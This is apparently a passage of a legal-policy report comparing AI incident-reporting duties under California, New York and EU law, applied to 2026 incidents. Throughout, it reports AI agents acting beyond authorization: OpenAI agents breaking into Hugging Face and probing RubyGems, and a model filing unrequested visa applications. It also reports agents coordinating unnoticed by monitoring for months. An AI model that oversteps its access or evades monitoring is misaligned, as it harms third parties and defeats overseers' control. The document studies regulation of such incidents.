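Earlier bills required reports of events that only raised the risk of disaster. Under the California Legislature's vetoed SB 1047, a developer would have had 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The version of New York's RAISE Act that lawmakers passed in June 2025 had a similar test, and it also covered known cases of critical harm. Both texts listed much the same events:

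- a model autonomously doing something that no user had requested;
- theft, escape, malicious use or unauthorized access involving the model's weights;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of the model, which SB 1047 limited to use that caused or materially enabled critical harm.

OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that these texts did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because its agents did something no user had requested and its controls failed. It could still have disputed whether the incident increased the risk of critical harm, but it would not have mattered whether the agents had deceived anyone. The unauthorized-use trigger could also have covered the gang's $3 billion attack, since it applied whether or not people were supervising the model.

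California's final list in SB 53 was narrower, partly because of industry pressure, and New York and Illinois later adopted it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

There are better reasons for a narrow list than the industry's preference for one. AI agents often do things nobody requested, and people misuse popular models every day. Under the earlier texts, developers would have had 72 hours to decide which of these events demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe. Some would have overreported to be safe, and a small state office could have struggled to find the serious cases. Governor Hochul raised a similar objection to the first RAISE text. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead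 of hypothetical harms.

Arnold and Llerena answer that the duty to report can be broad if a report contains little more than a date and a short description, because filing one takes little work. Lawmakers could keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymize reports of less urgent events, or send a brief notice first and the details once the incident is over.

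The reply to the vagueness objection is stronger still. SB 53's deception category is itself hard to apply, and a developer may need a full investigation to learn whether an event meets it, even though governments require incident reports so that they can start such investigations. The harm-based categories are easier to apply but less needed, because a government will usually hear about a billion-dollar cyberattack without the developer's help.

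Reason Foundation's principle also does not justify leaving out the Hugging Face break-in, because the break-in was a demonstrated event with a victim. The foundation values incident reporting because it provides information for improving the law. A requirement to report unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems would cover the break-in without requiring anyone to predict a catastrophe.

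### Proposals to widen the duty

OpenAI proposed something close to this on 21 August 2026, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. It asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potentially serious incidents. According to Constantin, OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

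This wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in but probably not Anthropic's visa applications, since the model submitted a form without breaking into anything. Monitoring is also different from reporting, so lawmakers would still need to specify what a developer must tell the state. An expert whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed noted another possible motive: new requirements could burden smaller competitors more than OpenAI. OpenAI says its new safeguards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". That is a reason to be careful about costly monitoring rules, but a weaker argument against requiring a short report to the state after a break-in.

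State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not think the work was finished. By September, Pho reported, he thought Newsom should have accepted the original, broader bill.

Newsom has moved in that direction. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), signed on 18 September, he asked the state's Government Operations Agency for advice on several possible amendments. One would expand the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently disclosed. Another would require a "kill switch" for frontier models. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) points out that this idea comes from the bill he vetoed.

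The agency's recommendations, which came out on 18 November, include broader incident reporting, mandatory safety standards and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Eight days earlier, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* had also urged California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

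The federal government also wants more disclosure. After Anthropic reported the visa applications, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a disclosure process, according to Hoefer. Federal agencies have also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. In late November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report after a breakout.

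None of these steps has changed the state definition. The two other AI safety laws Newsom signed in September concern independent verifiers and auditors. Changing what counts as a critical safety incident under SB 53 would require a new act of the Legislature, and since Newsom's last term ends in January 2027, his successor will probably decide whether to sign it.

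## Which cyberattacks must be reported in the EU, and whether the rules reach internal testing

The EU's reporting duty covers more cyberattacks than the state laws do. It applies whether people or an AI agent directed the attack, even if the damage is far below $1 billion. A developer would have to report the hypothetical $3 billion ransomware attack to the AI Office, and OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to it. But lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to models that a company is still testing, which affects what the European Commission can do about the break-ins of summer 2026.

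### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The report must also cover possible corrective measures. It must be made "without undue delay", but the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* sets no deadline in days.

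Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to make an incident reportable. For property, the Act sets no minimum sum and doesn't define when harm becomes "serious". The nearest guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), but it concerns a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and doesn't cover general-purpose models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft's factors include the significance of the damaged property and the permanence of the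 damage. If the AI Office applied those factors to general-purpose models, the permanent loss of a hospital's patient records could be serious even if the financial cost was modest.

EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. Data theft that exposes customers' records might therefore be reportable as a harm to fundamental rights, even if the attack destroys nothing.

In the EU, an indirect causal link between the model and the harm is enough, whereas the state laws require the model to contribute materially. If a model finds a software flaw and a gang later exploits it with its own tools, the model has at least indirectly led to the damage. A provider would have a weak argument that a model which did what a criminal asked neither malfunctioned nor suffered an "incident", because the definition lists incidents separately from malfunctions. Signatories to the Code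 of Practice also commit to describing the inputs that led to the harm and any circumvention of safeguards, which would make little sense if misuse by people did not count.

### The Code's deadlines and reports

The Code interprets "without undue delay" as a number of days, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model led to the harm. The table applies these deadlines to two of the attacks discussed earlier. The deadlines come from *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal.

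| Harm | Deadline for first report | Hugging Face break-in | $3 billion attack by a gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No | Possibly, if the damage to the ports is lasting |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Yes | Yes |
| Death | 10 days | No | No |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | Doubtful | Yes, to property |

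The first report must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It must also describe the provider's response and any recommendations to the authorities. A provider that lacks some of this information can still file, as long as it records what is missing. The provider then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from the provider's monitoring, such as near misses. These requirements go well beyond those of SB 53.

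The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Act legal writes that the Commission has said filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The deadlines in the table do not bind a provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, though it must still report without undue delay. The AI Office would probably still compare that provider's timing with the Code's deadlines, since no other official timetable exists for these models. A signatory that misses a deadline does not automatically violate the Act, but it loses the easiest way to prove compliance. Article 101 of the Act also requires the European Commission to consider commitments made in the Code when it sets a fine.

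### The ransomware attack and the Hugging Face break-in

The provider would clearly have to report the invented ransomware attack under EU law. The attack destroys data and ruins equipment, so it seriously harms property, and it is also a serious cybersecurity breach. The gang's supervision of the model takes the attack outside the state laws but makes no difference in the EU. If the provider suspected lasting disruption of the ports, it would have only two days to report. A temporary shutdown, however costly, might not count as the "irreversible" disruption that triggers this deadline.

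The Hugging Face break-in is a less clear case. It injured no one and did limited financial damage. It might have breached fundamental rights obligations if the agents obtained personal data. It best fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition has no such category.

On a strict reading, the Code cannot add to the Act, so the five-day deadline applies only when a breach also causes one of the harms in Article 3. On a broader reading, signatories, including OpenAI, have promised to report any serious breach that their models cause. This reading gives the Code's words more effect. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also conclude that the Act required this break-in to be reported, but warn that it may not require reports of future incidents.

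OpenAI seems to read the duty more narrowly for other incidents. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry that OpenAI's agents had used in May, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. OpenAI also filed nothing about a German-language website that its agents had turned into a message board. Euractiv notes that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be, so Soares (2026) is too certain in saying, in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act required a report about RubyGems.

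A provider also cannot report an incident it has not noticed. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents' coordination that preceded the Hugging Face break-in for about two months, until an unrelated outage revealed it. A deadline that starts when the provider learns of an incident does little in such a case, so the separate duty to keep track of incidents may matter more.

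### Does the Act cover a model before its release?

All of this assumes that the Act applies to the models involved, but two of its articles each seem to exclude unreleased models under test. Article 2, reproduced as amended in 2026 in Holistic AI's *Article 2*, applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market and excludes research, testing and development before that point. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release.

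Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was more cautious. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market, and that experts have no clear consensus on models still in testing.

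The Commission holds that the duties apply throughout a model's life, from the start of its main training run until its retirement. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires providers to assess and reduce risks from the *development* of models as well as from their sale and use. The Code similarly requires assessments before release. But these duties fall on providers of models that the Act covers, and they do not determine which models those are. Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, warns in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* against confusing the question of when the duties apply with the question of which models the Act covers.

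On the best reading of the text, the AI Office can examine how a company managed a model's risks during development once the company releases that model in the EU. It has a much weaker legal basis for doing so if the company never releases the model.

An unreleased model might still fall under the Act if its provider uses it internally. Putting an AI system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider places a model on the market if it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are excepted, but not if the model has systemic risk. Pistillo concludes that the Act arguably covers internal deployment, unless the sole purpose is scientific research, but arguably does not cover testing before internal deployment.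 Coverage of OpenAI's unreleased model could depend on whether staff in the EU were already using it for ordinary work.

### Does the exemption survive an escape?

The exemption for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Article 3 defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI's agents were operating in real conditions when they reached the open internet and attacked a real company, but an accidental escape does not fit this definition well.

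The Commission appears to rely on a different argument. An official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

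The purpose of the exemption supports the Commission's position. Under *Recital 25*, the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research. Neither aim requires protecting a break-in to another company's servers, which is not a "testing activity" in any ordinary sense.

Even if a model loses the exemption, the Act covers it only if something in Article 2's list of who is covered also applies, and an effect on the EU market is not on that list. The closest entry concerns AI systems whose output is used in the EU, and it does not mention general-purpose models. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service. The Commission's view is sensible policy, but for a model that no one has released or deployed, Scannell's reading of the text is better.

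### One released model and one unreleased

That question may not matter for the Hugging Face break-in. Agents built on two models took part, and one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been released and was available in Europe, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. The exemption covers only testing before a model reaches the market. If Sol was already on the EU market when the test took place, the exemption did not cover tests of Sol, and OpenAI had the full duties of a provider for that model.

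OpenAI could answer that it tested Sol in a form it had never sold, with some safeguards off. But Arnold and Llerena describe those safeguards as classifiers that block risky cyber activity, and switching off a filter around a model does not make it a different model. OpenAI might do better to argue that the unreleased model did the damage, although an indirect contribution by Sol would be enough.

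Küsters treats the affected model as unreleased and concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty. His argument would be more persuasive for a future break-in involving only unreleased models. The most demanding tests of dangerous abilities take place before release, so a duty that excluded unreleased models would miss some of the riskiest work. Küsters points out that aviation accident investigators examine test flights as well as commercial ones, and urges the Commission to clarify how providers should report incidents that occur during pre-release testing.

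### Events before 2 August 2026

The break-in also took place a few weeks before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, but the reporting duties already applied to providers.

A fine for conduct in July would be open to challenge, because Article 101, the Act's article on fines for these providers, did not yet apply and EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties. A fine for failures that continued or began after 2 August would be easier to defend, for example if a provider never updated its risk assessment after a break-in or left its follow-up reports incomplete. Under the same article, the Commission can also fine a provider for intentionally or negligently giving it false, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, regardless of when the underlying incident happened.

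### What the Commission has done so far

The Act lets the Commission request documents and information (Article 91), obtain access to a model and evaluate it (Article 92), and ask a provider to take corrective measures, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model (Article 93). These corrective measures suit products on the market better than models in a laboratory. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down one model and moved to another. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a provider has fixed the problem.

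So far the Commission has officially used only the first of these powers. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she did not name the recipients. The same day, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

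In November a spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

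On 4 December Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported no formal opening as of 6 December.

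Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Because such a case would not be about late or missing reports, the Commission could bring it over the Hugging Face break-in even though OpenAI reported that incident. The case would depend heavily on Article 55's mention of development.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give a company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only that court can interpret the Act authoritatively. The dispute over internal testing could therefore remain open long after any investigation begins.
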